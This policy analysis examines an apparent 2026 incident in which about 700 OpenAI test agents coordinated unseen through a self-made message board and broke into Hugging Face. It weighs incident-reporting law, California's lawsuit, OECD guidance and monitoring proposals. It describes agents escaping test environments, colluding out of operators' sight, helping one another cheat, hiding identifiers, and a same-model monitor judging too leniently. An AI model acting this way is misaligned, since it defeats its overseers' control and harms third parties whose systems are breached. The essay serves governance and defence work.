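Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one involving death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably excludes the break-in, although non-binding guidance from the Commission includes cybersecurity breaches. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

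These definitions depend mostly on how much damage an event does, which is a poor measure of what was alarming about this one. The intruders accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, a fairly modest loss. Hundreds of agents had also organised themselves for days without their operator noticing, which was much more worrying. A reporting rule could cover such coordination directly, for example by requiring a report whenever agents communicate through a channel their operator has not approved.

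### California's lawsuit

State prosecutors have gone further than the reporting rules. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced in August that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI. California sued the company on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mentions "coordinated actions by hundreds of individual autonomous AI agents". It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that the agents simply went rogue, alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance. It also says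 OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs have had similar incidents, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI overlooked warning signs. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals should have led to a faster response. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

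Because one company ran all 700 agents, a court doesn't have to decide how to divide the blame among several operators, which is the hardest question about liability for multi-agent systems. The state also doesn't have to prove that any agent, or anyone at OpenAI, intended to break in. Intent is a serious obstacle under the federal law against hacking, which, as Fischer and Presta note, requires proof of intentional access without authorisation.

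The civil penalties could be small. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the computing credits that Wijk and colleagues used in six days. A different count could produce a much larger sum. California also wants orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up related profits, and these probably matter more than the penalties.

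### The OECD on uncertainty

On 4 December, the OECD published *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé that begins with the recent escapes of agents from test environments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The authors argue that governments often can't estimate how likely such events are or how bad they would be. They present a guide, developed with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, that advises governments to make society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to change course as they learn more. The post carries the usual disclaimer that its views are the authors' own.

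Hugging Face's response is a good argument for this approach, because the company stopped the intrusion without predicting that a customer's test agents would attack it or knowing who was responsible.

But resilience can leave potential victims paying for risks that others create. California argues in its complaint that businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The two positions are compatible if developers must also limit the spread of harm, since stopping the agents would have cost OpenAI far less than preparing for them would cost every website.

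### Recording 700 agents as one incident

The OECD also has definitions that governments can use to record such events. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* defines an "AI incident" as involving actual harm and an "AI hazard" as involving potential danger, and it lets each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address. Under these definitions, the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May was a hazard, and by 11 July there was an incident. The definitions do not require a single system to have caused the harm.

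The OECD documents these events in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database meant to give policymakers evidence. Users can filter it by features such as the type and level of harm, who was harmed, and the AI's task and level of autonomy. They can't filter by the number of agents or whether the agents interacted, so an official looking for failures between agents would have to search or read the entries.

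The July break-in would be hard to record on a form designed for one system. A single entry would hide that hundreds of agents took part. But 700 entries, one for each agent, would greatly exaggerate the number of attacks, and many would describe something minor, such as an agent passing on a file. A single entry would work if the form also had fields for how many agents there were, who ran them, which models they used, and whether their operator had allowed them to communicate.

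The analyst would also need to revise the entry, because people had assumed that one or two agents were responsible until the August investigation (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). In November, Boone still described the attacker as OpenAI's "AI agent". A database that kept the first version of the entry would not record the incident as a multi-agent failure.

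### Whether the proposed safeguards would have helped

Four of the five actions proposed after the IASEAI workshop are directly relevant to the break-in. The judgements that follow are analysis, since nobody can test how different safeguards would have changed what happened in July.

**Identification** would mainly have helped investigators document the event, since they had to trace messages back to agents that had made up their own names. If traffic from OpenAI's test systems had carried an identifier, Hugging Face might have learned whose agents they were when it detected the intrusion, at least four days before OpenAI told it. But Hugging Face stopped the attack without that information, and an agent breaking into a system has good reason to hide its identifier. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents.

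**Joint testing** might have prevented the attack. OpenAI could have given a few dozen agents impossible tasks and a shared folder on a sealed network, then watched whether they helped one another cheat. It would not have needed any other company's agents. OpenAI later discovered that unauthorised communication had increased during training, so the tendency was there to detect. However, the July evaluation was also a test, and a joint test would need stronger containment than that one had. OpenAI would also have had to act on the result, and the later evaluation went ahead despite what its staff saw in May.

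Monitoring would probably have prevented the break-in, or at least shortened it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, which is about nine days before the alert it received. The estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI has improved its monitors with hindsight. Its staff must now pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agents would have exchanged about 280 messages in that time at their average July rate, but the attack developed over days, so half an hour would have been fast enough.

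A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may be too lenient, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes was when it reviewed the transcripts. The monitor would also need to review the agents' activity together, since a note left by one agent may seem harmless until hundreds of agents reply to it.

**Incident reporting** would mostly have documented the attack, though a broader rule might have helped to prevent it. GovAI wants developers to report near misses and incidents during training and internal testing. If California had required this with its 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had until about mid-June to report what its staff observed in late May. That is roughly three weeks before the agents set up the July board. A regulator could then have asked what OpenAI was doing about it. But a company can report only what it recognises as a near miss, and the people in charge of OpenAI's response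 in early July didn't know what the board meant.

Reports can still help to prevent the next incident. After the break-in, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had missed or not disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Delays make reports less useful. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

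Matias and Zhang also want independent reporting to cover agents that run on freely available models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Nobody would be able to read every agent's reasoning and switch them all off, as OpenAI could, so reports from victims might be the first sign of an attack.
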